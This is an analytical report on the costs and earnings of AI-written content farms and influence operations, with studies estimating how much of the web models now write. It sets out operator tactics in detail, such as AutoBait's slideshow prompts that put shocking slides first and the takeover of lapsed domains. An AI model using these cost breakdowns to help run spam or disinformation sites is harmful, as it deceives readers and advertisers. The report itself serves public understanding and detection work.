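Nobody has published a full budget that would give the value of *r*, but some of the operations suggest how much work is involved. The organisers of Trolling Stone wanted each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, 10 million posts in a year would take about 1,370 accounts working every day, plus replacements for those that platforms remove. In the June 2026 cases, one group's reports dealt at length with building believable accounts and keeping them active, which someone has to do however little the text costs.

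In a proposal linked to Rybar, the most ambitious project in Africa would cost up to \$600,000 a year. The same user's plan for election interference included local agents and large public events as well as online posts. At Musser's average wage and output, the whole \$600,000 would pay people to write about 1.4 million posts. A model could write 10 million for \$200, but the operator would still need somewhere to publish them.

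Distribution is much cheaper for an operator that already has an audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, so each extra post reaches many people at almost no cost. For such an operator, *r* is low and cheap text is worth more than it is to a newcomer who has to build an audience first. The same is true of a campaign that only wants to bury a subject under irrelevant comments, as long as the platform doesn't remove them.

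The operations that planted articles in real outlets had a different reason to use a model, which was to write better English. If the Iranian articles averaged 1,000 words, paying people to write 100 of them would have cost about \$1,000 at the content-mill rate of 1 cent a word, or \$10,000 at the 10 cents assumed for commercial copy. Spread over 15 months, either sum is trivial for a government or a firm working for one. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. Musser's cost model leaves out this gain in quality, which may matter far more than the saving on wages for a small campaign aimed at editors.

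## What does a website of machine-written articles cost and earn?

Most machine-written news sites exist to earn advertising money. The owner pays for the articles and the set-up, and sometimes pays to attract visitors, while advertising networks pay the owner for the ads visitors see. Text is now the smallest of these costs. A site that copies its pictures from elsewhere can recover the cost of an article from a few views, so its profit depends almost entirely on whether it gets readers from Google or elsewhere.

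### An itemised bill from 2024

In June 2024 a journalist at 404 Media, a technology news site, paid a freelancer in Turkey to build an automated rival called Prototype.Press. The software collected new articles from five publications, including 404 Media, had ChatGPT rewrite them and published the results without anyone checking them. It published 53 articles in one day.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
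| Freelancer's fee | \$250.00 |
| Domain name and a year's hosting | \$59.88 |
| Plug-in that copies articles from other sites | \$42.00 |
| Tax and service fees | \$13.75 |
| Total | \$365.63 |

The bill doesn't cover tokens, because 404 Media already had access to OpenAI's API. It doesn't cover generated pictures either, because the freelancer advised that they would cost more and were "not 100% accurate". The site copied pictures from the original articles instead.

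At 53 articles a day, the site would publish about 19,300 a year, and the whole bill would come to 1.9 cents per article. Tokens would add very little at November 2026 prices. If GPT-6 Luna read a 1,000-word source and wrote 1,000 tokens for each article, the tokens would cost about 0.065 cents per article, or \$13 a year, which is less than a quarter of the cost of hosting.

Automated sites of this kind are older than language models. The plug-in has been on sale since 2011 and has sold almost 40,000 copies. Before ChatGPT, its users could run copied articles through a "spinner", a program that replaces words with synonyms. ChatGPT mainly improved the text. The journalist found no factual errors in the rewritten articles, although some referred oddly to "the author", meaning the writer whose work the site had copied.

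People still sell ready-made sites. The Fiverr listing *I will create a fully automated ai auto blogging website*, from a seller who joined in April 2026, includes advertising slots, but buyers must supply their own OpenAI key. In *I Published 126 Articles in One Day Using AI Agents*, a pseudonymous developer, Ironic Law Doctor, describes publishing them on 25 March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a server that cost \$39 a month. At that pace the server costs about 1 cent per article, and tokens at the November price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would add roughly another cent. This is one person's unchecked account, but the costs are close to 404 Media's.

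### What an AutoBait article costs

In March 2026, Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, described a larger and more elaborate operation, a network of more than 200 websites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs. They named it AutoBait. Its operators had left their prompts in the JavaScript, the code that a web page sends to each visitor's browser. The three work for DoubleVerify, which checks where online advertisements appear and sells software that keeps them off such sites, so the company benefits if advertisers think the problem is large. But it published the prompts in full, which lets readers check the costs.

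AutoBait's articles are slideshows. Under the main prompt, each slide should have a headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words, and the most shocking slides should come first. The language model uses a second prompt to describe a suitable picture for each slide. The picture should look like an ordinary phone snapshot, and an image generator called Flux 1.1 Pro makes it.

Nagornov and colleagues estimate that each slide costs 4 cents and that a page may cost less than \$2.25. Some articles have as many as 56 slides, which would cost \$2.24 at that rate, so the page estimate seems to cover only the images.

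The prompts are detailed enough to estimate the rest. The visible text of a 56-slide article is about 3,700 words, or 5,000 tokens. If each picture description is 100 words, the descriptions add about 7,500 output tokens and 52,000 input tokens, because the model rereads about 600 words of instructions for every slide. The table uses the low, middle and top token prices from November 2026, with no reasoning tokens.

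| Part of a 56-slide article | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that visitors see | 0.25 cents | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| Descriptions for the image generator | 0.9 cents | 18 cents | 72 cents |
| Images | \$2.24 | \$2.24 | \$2.24 |
| Total | \$2.25 | \$2.47 | \$3.16 |

With the cheapest model, the text that visitors see accounts for about a thousandth of the cost. With one of the best models it accounts for only 6 percent, and the operators would pay more than three times as much for the picture descriptions as for that text. Nagornov and colleagues call AutoBait's language model "high-end", but the exposed settings name only the image generator. Token prices were higher in March, but at the \$25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus in July, the visible text would still have cost only about 12 cents.

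The \$2.25 is also the cost of the longest articles. An article with ten slides would need only 40 cents' worth of images.

### How many views pay for an article?

An article pays for itself once it reaches this number of views:

break-even views = 1,000 × cost of the article ÷ income per thousand views

AJ Kohn, a consultant who helps companies rank higher in search results, told 404 Media that some automated sites earn \$20 per thousand views, basing the estimate on sites Kohn runs on the side. That rate may be too high for a crude site that few advertisers want, so the table also shows assumed rates of \$5 and \$1. The first two rows include Prototype.Press's set-up costs, spread over a year's articles.

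| Article | Cost | Views needed at \$20 | At \$5 | At \$1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, with a copied picture | 2 cents | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Machine-written, with one generated picture | 6 cents | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| AutoBait's longest slideshow | \$2.25 | 113 | 450 | 2,250 |
| Written by a person at 1 cent a word | \$10 | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Without the set-up costs, the text of the first article costs 0.065 cents, which a single view would cover even at \$1 per thousand.

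AutoBait's slideshows cost more than the first two articles, but each visitor can see far more ads. A slide has room for eight banners. If advertisers pay \$1 per thousand ads shown, a visitor who leaves after the first slide brings in 0.8 cents, and the operators would need about 280 such visitors to recover \$2.25. Visitors who click through ten slides bring in 8 cents each, so 28 would be enough. Five who reached the last slide would bring in nearly enough. The banners also change every few seconds, so slow readers bring in more. This explains why the operators pay for so many pictures and why the prompt puts the most shocking slides first.

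These figures assume that the operator pays nothing to attract visitors. An operator can also advertise elsewhere to attract them, and profit if each visitor brings in more than the click cost. If a click costs 5 cents, for example, the visitor has to see 50 banners, or about six slides, for the operator to break even. Ten thousand such visitors would cost \$500, over 200 times as much as the longest article.

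Another way to get visitors is to take over a website that already has some. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*, many of AutoBait's domains once belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse. One belonged to a financial blogger who died. The operators inherited each site's history and some of its traffic. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarises *WIRED*'s reporting on an entrepreneur in Serbia who runs more than 2,000 taken-over sites, including that of the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily*.

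Nagornov and colleagues say that once a page has recovered its production costs, everything else is "pure margin", but their own figures leave the size of that margin in doubt. If 200 sites each published two dozen articles a day, as their description suggests, the network would produce 144,000 articles a month. If those were full-length, their images would cost over \$320,000. The network has generated tens of millions of impressions. At \$1 per thousand, 50 million impressions would bring in \$50,000, enough to pay for about 22,000 full-length articles. Nobody outside the network knows its actual income, and AutoBait could still have been profitable if most articles were much shorter, if many sites published less often, or if DoubleVerify saw only some of the impressions.

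### What successful sites earn

The highest reported earnings come from sites that Google recommends to large numbers of people. Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist, has tracked machine-written news sites since early 2024. In *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), he says that some sites earn hundreds or thousands of dollars a day, and that two publishers made more than \$2 million in three months from a single English-language site. At Kohn's rate of \$20 per thousand views, that site would have needed about 100 million views, or more than a million a day.

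These readers came from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's app and on Android phones. Google doesn't pay the sites for appearing there. The owners earn money when readers click through and see advertisements supplied by Google's AdSense network (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*). Some owners instead sell "backlinks", links that make another website rank higher in search results, and can make money this way even if their sites have hardly any readers.

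Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media, which buys established publications and fills them with machine-written articles, many thousands a month across the network. In 2025 the company said that its sites had more than 50 million page views a month, which is hard for outsiders to verify. Fifty million views would earn \$1 million a month at \$20 per thousand views, \$250,000 at \$5 and \$50,000 at \$1. Even if the company published 10,000 articles a month, each would average 5,000 views, far more than a machine-written article needs to break even. But the company also had to buy the publications. Former insiders say that it dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024.

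Cheap articles don't guarantee an audience. Prototype.Press had almost no visitors before 404 Media hid it from the public. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes The Wire by Acutus, which also attracted almost no readers. The site published 94 articles over several months, almost all of them favourable to a public relations firm's clients or causes. The firm gained no influence from the site, but it spent next to nothing on writing, since the text for 94 articles would cost about 6 cents with Luna.

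Larger companies can lose money this way too. Dupré (2026), in *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically*, reports that Paradium.AI, formerly the Arena Group, announced heavy losses for the third quarter of 2026 after going "all in" on AI. The losses may have had other causes, but lower writing costs did not prevent them.

### How many content farms are there?

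The most widely quoted count comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In May 2023, *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) reported 49 sites that appeared to be almost entirely machine-written. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) put the total at 1,121 in November 2024, and NewsGuard (2026) announced 3,006 in March 2026. Jordaan reported 3,749 in July.

These totals do not measure growth very well, because NewsGuard changed its method. In 2023, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, NewsGuard searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce and then used software to classify the text. This would have found the most careless sites first. By March 2026 it was using a detector from Pangram Labs to find sites with a substantial amount of machine-written text, and analysts then removed false positives.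 A site counts only if it doesn't disclose its use of AI and its presentation would lead an ordinary reader to assume people wrote the articles. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds that there must be strong evidence that nobody checks the articles properly before publication.

In March 2026 NewsGuard said that the total was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. At that rate it would have reached at least 4,200 by mid-July, but the July figure was 3,749, an increase of under 200 a month. That figure may have been a few weeks old when Jordaan published it. The new detector may also have quickly found many sites that already existed, with growth slowing once those were counted.

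Manach counts far more sites, 15,000 in French alone. He looks for evidence such as invented journalists, impossible publishing rates and advertising accounts shared by many sites, rather than using detectors, which he thinks make too many mistakes. Neither count is complete, and his also includes sites that exist to hold links, whereas NewsGuard counts news and information sites.

Some of these sites don't depend on advertising. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites it has identified to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, so about one in eight may have been worth running even without income.

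### What limits the income

Search engines are the main obstacle for most sites. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It ran the English-language articles through a detector made by Surfer and counted an article as machine-written if more than half of its text appeared to be. Only 14 percent of the articles were machine-written, although Graphite estimated that machine-written articles already outnumbered human-written ones among new publications. Among articles in first place, the share was 7 percent.

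The true shares may be even lower. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that in Graphite's tests the detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of articles published before ChatGPT and missed 0.6 percent of those written by GPT-4o. If it had the same error rates on the search results, models wrote about 10 percent of the ranking articles and 3 percent of those in first place. But the detector may miss more text that other models wrote or that people edited, in which case the true shares would be higher.

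Graphite also compared pairs of pages that ranked for the same search term, one written by a person and one by a model, and found that the human-written page tended to rank higher. This doesn't prove that Google penalises machine-written text, because new automated sites usually have few links from other websites, and links help a page to rank. Many of the human-written pages may have built up their position over years. An operator who buys or takes over an established site avoids both disadvantages. Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract search traffic, suggests that articles drafted by a model and heavily edited by a person may do better, but it hasn't tested this.

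Google's Discover recommendations have been easier to exploit than its search results. Manach found that in the summer of 2025 almost 20 percent of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most were machine-written. In Graphite's search data for the same summer, the detector confidently classified only 4.7 percent of articles on news topics as machine-written. The first figure is a share of sites and the second a share of articles, so they aren't directly comparable. But Discover shows people articles they haven't searched for, so a sensational headline can attract readers without competing for a search term. Manach believes Discover's software also counted anger as interest, because people spent a long time on false articles to check them and complain.

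Even sites that rank well are getting fewer visitors from search. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites an estimate that worldwide search traffic fell 15 percent in the year to July 2025, as Google's AI summaries answered more questions directly. A content farm that needs 20 views per article can survive this drop much more easily than a newspaper that has to pay reporters.

**Advertisers' blocklists** reduce what each view is worth. Most advertisers buy space through automated auctions and don't choose the websites, so well-known companies often fund content farms without realising it. NewsGuard found 141 major brands advertising on such sites over two months. NewsGuard and DoubleVerify sell data that tells the buying software which sites to avoid. A blocked site attracts fewer bidders, so its income per thousand views should fall. If it fell from \$5 to \$1, AutoBait's longest articles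 would need 2,250 views instead of 450 to cover their cost, which could make many of them unprofitable. The 2-cent article would need 20 views instead of four, so blocklists are a much weaker deterrent to sites that don't pay for pictures. Blocklists also can't include a site until somebody has found it.

**Platform rules** don't ban articles just for being machine-written. According to 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*, Google doesn't focus on whether a person or a model wrote an article. Its spam policy covers content produced mainly to manipulate search rankings, whatever the method. Google told Waugh that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Manach's figures.

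Enforcement often comes after a site has made its money. Kohn told 404 Media that automated sites tend to work for only a short time, but could easily get 500,000 clicks before Google noticed. At an advertising rate of \$20 per thousand, those clicks would earn \$10,000, so at Prototype.Press's price an operator could break even with one successful site and 26 failures. At \$1 per thousand they would earn \$500, which would pay for the successful site but not for even one failure as well. Google can therefore make the business unattractive without catching every site, provided it catches most of them early and blocklists keep the advertising rate low.

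Operators who buy established publications have more to lose, because they can't replace a publication with years of reputation for \$366. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, report that most of Brown Brothers Media's traffic seemed to come from Google, which took no lasting action when they first asked about the company. That appeared to change after their investigation came out in September 2026, and by the end of the month the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

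## How much of the web is written by machines?

Models write about half of the new English-language articles on the web. Their share of all English-language pages is smaller, somewhere between a tenth and a third, partly because many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Researchers estimate these shares by running a detector on a sample of pages, and the result depends heavily on which pages they sample. Counts of content farms, such as NewsGuard's, don't show what share of the web the farms make up.

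### Four measurements

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only articles and listicles (articles in the form of a list). The agency drew 55,400 of them from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that saves a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Each page had to be in English and have at least 100 words, a publication date and a label in its code marking it as an article. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on every page and averaged their results.

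*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pew Research Center, included every type of page and sampled 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. The researchers used a detector called Open Pangram, which scores a text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and counted pages that scored at least 0.2.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages by the month the Internet Archive, another non-profit library of web pages, first saved them. They tested the longest paragraph on each page and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

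The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages in all languages, each with at least 500 characters of main text. It corrects its results for detector errors.

| Study | Pages and dates | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | English articles, published January 2020 – March 2026 | Mainly machine-written | 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 |
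| Bestvater and colleagues | All types of English page, saved January 2021 – July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% of all pages in July 2026, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages, first saved August 2022 – May 2025 | Generated or assisted by AI | About 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages in all languages, saved January 2019 – August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI | 23.6% of all pages in August 2026, 32.8% of English-only pages |

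### Why the answers differ

The two Pew figures come from the same snapshot. Much of the archive predates ChatGPT's release, which brings the overall share down to 10 percent. If the pages with dates were typical, the two figures would imply that only about a quarter of the snapshot was newer than ChatGPT.

The dated pages probably aren't typical, though. According to Pew Research Center, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code. Blogs and news sites usually date what they publish, while shops and small businesses often don't, so the 35 percent may describe articles better than new pages in general. The estimate is also based on at most 1,500 pages, which makes it uncertain by two or three percentage points.

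That figure is closer to Graphite's 50 percent than it looks, because it covers everything published since November 2022, including the early months when few articles were machine-written. Graphite's 50 percent covers only one recent quarter. If publishers put out the same number of articles each year, Graphite's figures would average just under 40 percent over the whole period.

Dolezal and colleagues' figure of 35 percent is harder to reconcile with Graphite's, which was nearly 50 percent at about the same time. The type of page is probably the main reason for the difference. Dolezal and colleagues included any page with a long enough paragraph, while Graphite kept only articles, which people often publish in bulk to attract search traffic. Dolezal and colleagues would also have counted an old page as new if the Internet Archive discovered it late, which would lower the share of machine-written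 pages.

Half of new articles may be machine-written, but the share varies greatly with the publisher. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI in about 9 percent, mostly at small local papers.

The definitions also differ, but this can't explain why Graphite's share is the highest. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be machine-written, while the other studies also count text that a person wrote and a model edited. Their broader definition should give a higher share, but they found lower ones. Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9 percent of the articles in Graphite's sample, so counting them would probably have changed Graphite's result little.

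*DeGenTWeb* cites a 2025 study by the marketing software company Ahrefs that uses a much broader definition. The study's title says that 74 percent of new pages "include AI content" (*DeGenTWeb* (2026)), which could describe a page with one machine-written paragraph. A detector may find nothing, however, when someone asks a model for an outline and then writes every sentence themselves.

The archives also have gaps. Common Crawl can't save pages that require a login, content inside apps or sites that block its software, so it misses most social media and many articles behind paywalls. If publishers that charge for access use models less than free sites do, their absence makes the machine-written share look too high. The Internet Archive saves some sites far more often than others. Dolezal and colleagues limited the influence of heavily archived sites, and Visokay and colleagues report that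 the Dolezal team took one page per site. A site with a million pages therefore counts the same as one with ten, so the result describes websites more than pages.

### How detector errors change a share

A detector can miss machine-written text, and it can also flag text that a person wrote. The share of pages it flags is therefore:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

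Detection errors can lead researchers to overestimate the share of machine-written pages when it is low and underestimate it when it is high. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram detected 72 percent of the machine-written English texts in one large test collection and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only web pages saved before 2022. At those rates, if models wrote 20 of 1,000 pages, the detector would find about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 44 others, giving a share of 5.8 percent instead of 2. If models wrote 500 of the pages, it would find 360 and wrongly flag about 22, giving 38 percent instead of 50.

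Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The table applies this to three published results. Graphite's rates are averages across its three detectors. Pew's false-alarm rates are the shares of pages from before ChatGPT's release that its detector flagged. Pew didn't publish a detection rate, so the table uses the 72 percent above, although Pew set its threshold differently.

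| Result | Observed share | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, new articles, early 2026 | 49.9% | 1.7% | 98.9% | 49.6% |
| The same, with an assumed lower detection rate | 49.9% | 1.7% | 80% | 61.6% |
| Pew, all pages, July 2026 | 10% | 1% | 72% | 12.7% |
| Pew, .edu pages, 2026 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 72% | 0.7% |

Graphite's errors are too small to matter much if its detection rate is right. The agency measured that rate on 2,000 unedited articles each from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but did not test drafts that a person had reworked. Those could be much harder to detect, and the second row shows how much that could matter.

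About half of the pages that Pew's detector flagged as machine-written on university sites, which mostly use .edu addresses, in 2026 were probably false alarms. The figure for American government sites is even less reliable, because it is based on about five flagged pages out of 669.

Detector errors also explain part of the difference between Graphite's two studies. The first, in 2025, used only the Surfer detector, which mistakes more human-written articles for machine-written ones. The shares of machine-written articles in that study were 3.3 percentage points higher on average. When half of all articles are machine-written, the published error rates account for about 1.5 points of that difference.

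### Old pages as a check

People wrote nearly everything on the web before 2022, so when a detector flags a page from that time, it is almost always a false alarm. This lets researchers measure false alarms on real web pages, which can be very different from the texts in a test collection. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1 percent of human-written test texts, but it flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only web pages and 28.5 percent of old pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that standard page templates caused many of them.

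Earlier models such as GPT-2 could have written a few of those pages. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the pages, including 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, neither of which was among the 1,593, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly mistakes.

Graphite's version of this check is slightly weaker because its 15,700 articles, though dated before ChatGPT's release, came from a 2026 copy of Common Crawl. A site owner could have rewritten an old article with a model and kept the original date. Such rewrites would make the measured false-alarm rate too high, but by less than 2 percentage points, since the measured rate is itself under 2 percent.

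Testing a detector on old pages can't show how much machine-written text it misses, because those pages contain hardly any. It also can't show whether false alarms have become more common since 2022, which may have happened if people have picked up phrases from chatbots.

The studies are also less independent than they appear, because all four use at least one detector made by Pangram. If its detectors make the same mistakes, comparing the studies won't reveal them. Graphite's other two detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero, are from different companies and show a similar trend for articles. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, Binoculars, which works on a different principle, but in their fitted model it was barely better than chance at telling machine-written pages from human-written ones. Their result therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

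Pew found 10 percent, while Visokay and colleagues found 32.8 percent for English-only pages. Both used Open Pangram and Common Crawl, and their last snapshots were a month apart. Correcting for errors raises Pew's figure to about 13 percent, which leaves most of the gap.

Much of the remaining gap may come from short pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, which made up 42 percent of those in the archive. Pew doesn't mention such a limit in its published method. If models wrote none of the short pages in Pew's sample, its corrected machine-written share for the longer ones would be about 22 percent. Pew may also have included bilingual pages, for which Visokay and colleagues found a share of only 20.2 percent. Combining those with their English-only pages gives about 28 percent. Different thresholds and ways of extracting the text could account for some of the difference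 between 22 and 28 percent.

### Has the growth stopped?

The machine-written share of new articles seems to have stopped growing in early 2025. Graphite estimated it at 49.6 percent in the first quarter of that year, 50.9 percent in the last quarter and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. With about 3,000 articles per quarter, changes of about a point are within the sampling error, but a return to the growth of 2023 would have been obvious. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because machine-written articles rank poorly in search.

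Dolezal and colleagues' data end in May 2025, too early to test this. The two studies of all pages show growth speeding up:

| Series | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, .com pages | 1.7 points, from early 2024 to early 2025 | 3.9 points, from early 2025 to early 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues, all pages | 4.6 points a year, February 2023 – January 2025 | 8.1 points a year, January 2025 – August 2026 |
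| Visokay and colleagues, English-only pages | 6.7 points a year, February 2023 – January 2025 | 10.8 points a year, January 2025 – August 2026 |

The share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new pages has levelled off, because new pages gradually replace old ones. If each year's new pages replace a random selection of existing ones:

yearly growth = share of pages replaced × (machine-written share of new pages − machine-written share of all pages)

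This explains why growth continued, but not why it sped up. Based on Visokay and colleagues' figures, the machine-written share of English-only pages was about 3 percent in February 2023, 16 percent in January 2025 and 33 percent in August 2026, so it averaged about 9 percent in the first period and 24 percent in the second. Graphite's share of new articles averaged roughly 34 percent in the first period and 50 percent in the second. The difference between new and existing pages was about 25 points both times, so the growth rate should have stayed the same, but it rose by 60 percent.

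For both sets of figures to be right, new pages would have to replace about 42 percent of the archive each year in the second period, up from 27 percent in the first. The machine-written share could also have risen on pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as product descriptions and small-business websites, or site owners could have used a model to rewrite old pages.

Some of the acceleration may also be an error. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed only once, at the start of 2022. In a small trial, they let the false-alarm rate change gradually instead. With that change, the late rise in flags was attributed to growing detector error, and the estimated machine-written share fell towards the end, to between 9 and 22 percent. They couldn't tell from the data which version was right. Most other changes to the main model's assumptions kept the August 2026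 share between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. But Pew's series rises without any such model, and a check with a commercial Pangram detector also showed an increase.

Word counts offer some evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that models use heavily, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The frequency of these words rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2024, and was still 26 in 2026. This is consistent with the machine-written share of new pages having levelled off. But em dashes, which models also use heavily, became more than twice as common between early 2024 and 2026. Newer models may use different words and punctuation from older ones, so neither count can establish whether the share is still growing.

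The plateau is therefore well supported for English-language articles up to March 2026, but not for the web as a whole.

### The forecast of 90 percent by 2026

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *Facing reality?*, a report on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings and images of people. The report cites unnamed experts who thought "as much as 90 % of online content may be synthetically generated" by 2026. News stories and blog posts often misreport this upper limit as Europol's own prediction that AI would produce 90 percent of online content by that year.

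The prediction also covered media other than text. Europol's next sentence defines synthetic media as media generated or manipulated using AI, which would include a retouched photograph. According to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*, the agency published the report on 28 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

Europol's footnote cites a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a writer on technology and politics. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, she said instead that some experts expected up to 90 percent of online *audiovisual* content to be synthetic by the end of the decade. That forecast excludes text and extends to about 2030.

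Similar predictions came from people with products to sell. Victor Riparbelli is the chief executive of Synthesia, which makes AI video software for companies. In October 2025, he recalled predicting five years earlier that AI would generate 95 percent of internet content by 2025 (Riparbelli, 2025, *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*). He admitted that the share was hard to measure but still expected it to approach that figure.

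The figure of 90 percent by 2026 was far too high for text. The highest share of all pages in these studies is 33 percent, and that covers only longer English-language pages. Even among new articles, where models write the most, the share is about half. None of the four studies covered images or video, so they can't test the forecast Schick described.

### Pages published and pages read

All four studies give a page the same weight however many people read it. Visokay and colleagues come closest to measuring what people see, because they sort sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The score can also be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a site.

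In August 2026, models had written or edited 11.6 percent of pages on the best-connected sites, which include Yahoo, the *Financial Times* and Harvard University. On the least-connected 90 percent of sites, the share was 27.5 percent. These are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The least-connected 99 percent of sites hold 70.5 percent of the pages and account for 78.8 percent of the increase since December 2021.

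Visokay and colleagues give exact shares for three of their six groups, and the other three should fall between those values. Combining these shares with the time a random visitor would spend in each group gives a rough estimate that 16 to 21 percent of the pages the visitor saw would be machine-written or machine-edited, compared with 23.6 percent of all existing pages.

People find articles through search engines and app recommendations rather than by following links at random. Graphite found that only 14 percent of the articles ranking in search engines were machine-written, but the share can be higher among recommended articles, as Manach found with Google Discover. People also spend much of their time on social media, which Common Crawl mostly can't reach. Graphite suspects that machine-written articles get less traffic than human-written ones, but hasn't measured this.

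## What does cheap, plentiful text reveal about who runs generators?

Models write about half of new English-language articles, and each article costs them almost nothing. It is tempting to conclude that a great many people and organisations must be running generators. Written out, the argument is:

1. Text is now cheap and abundant.
2. Only generators can make text cheap and abundant.
3. Therefore, many different actors are running generators.

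The first premise is true, although readers of the web can see only that text is plentiful, because a page looks the same whether its publisher paid 0.05 cents or \$500 for the text. The second premise is false, and even if it were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

"Running a generator" is also ambiguous. In the strictest sense, a company runs a generator when it keeps a model on its own chips. Its API customers only send prompts, and a website owner may buy finished articles from one of those customers. According to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), remarks by Google's chief executive, more than 9 million developers were building with Google's models each month. Those who used the API all relied on Google's machines.

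### Cheap text before language models

Before ChatGPT, publishers could fill a website cheaply by using content mills, article spinners or programs like Lsjbot, or by copying other people's articles.

Machine translation added far more text. Free translation software has been online since 1997. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on the web using 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020, well before ChatGPT. They grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages into sets of translations. Of these translated sentences, 57.1 percent belonged to sets covering three or more languages, but only 9.4 percent of all English sentences in the archive and 17.5 percent of French ones had a translation.

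Several findings suggest that software did most of this translating. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the lower its translations scored on an automatic measure of quality. Sentences in eight or more languages were also shorter and more predictable than those in only two, and 40.1 percent of them were general conversation or opinion, compared with 22.5 percent of those in two. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of these conversational sentences online and found that the vast majority came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. They concluded that publishers had probably written the articles in English and then translated them in bulk, both to earn advertising money. A sample of 100 sentences on one topic can't show how common this was.

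The sets with eight or more languages contained between ten and eleven sentences on average, so a publisher could turn one cheap English article into about ten pages without writing anything new. Site owners didn't need their own translation system. The makers of another collection of web text told Thompson and colleagues that filtering out common translation plug-ins had removed most of their matched sentences in many smaller languages. Many sites may therefore have relied on a few companies' software.

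A large amount of text is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that language models wrote it. The estimate for new articles avoids this problem because it comes from detectors, but a detector can at best show that a model wrote the text, not who ran the model.

### How few operators could write it all?

If models wrote 10 million new 1,500-token articles a day, they would produce 15 billion tokens. At \$0.50 per million tokens, that would cost \$7,500 a day, or about \$2.7 million a year, which one small firm could pay.

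The firm would also need few machines. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, can generate about 400,000 tokens a second, even when each prompt is 8,000 tokens long. At that speed, one rack could write the day's 10 million articles in about ten and a half hours.

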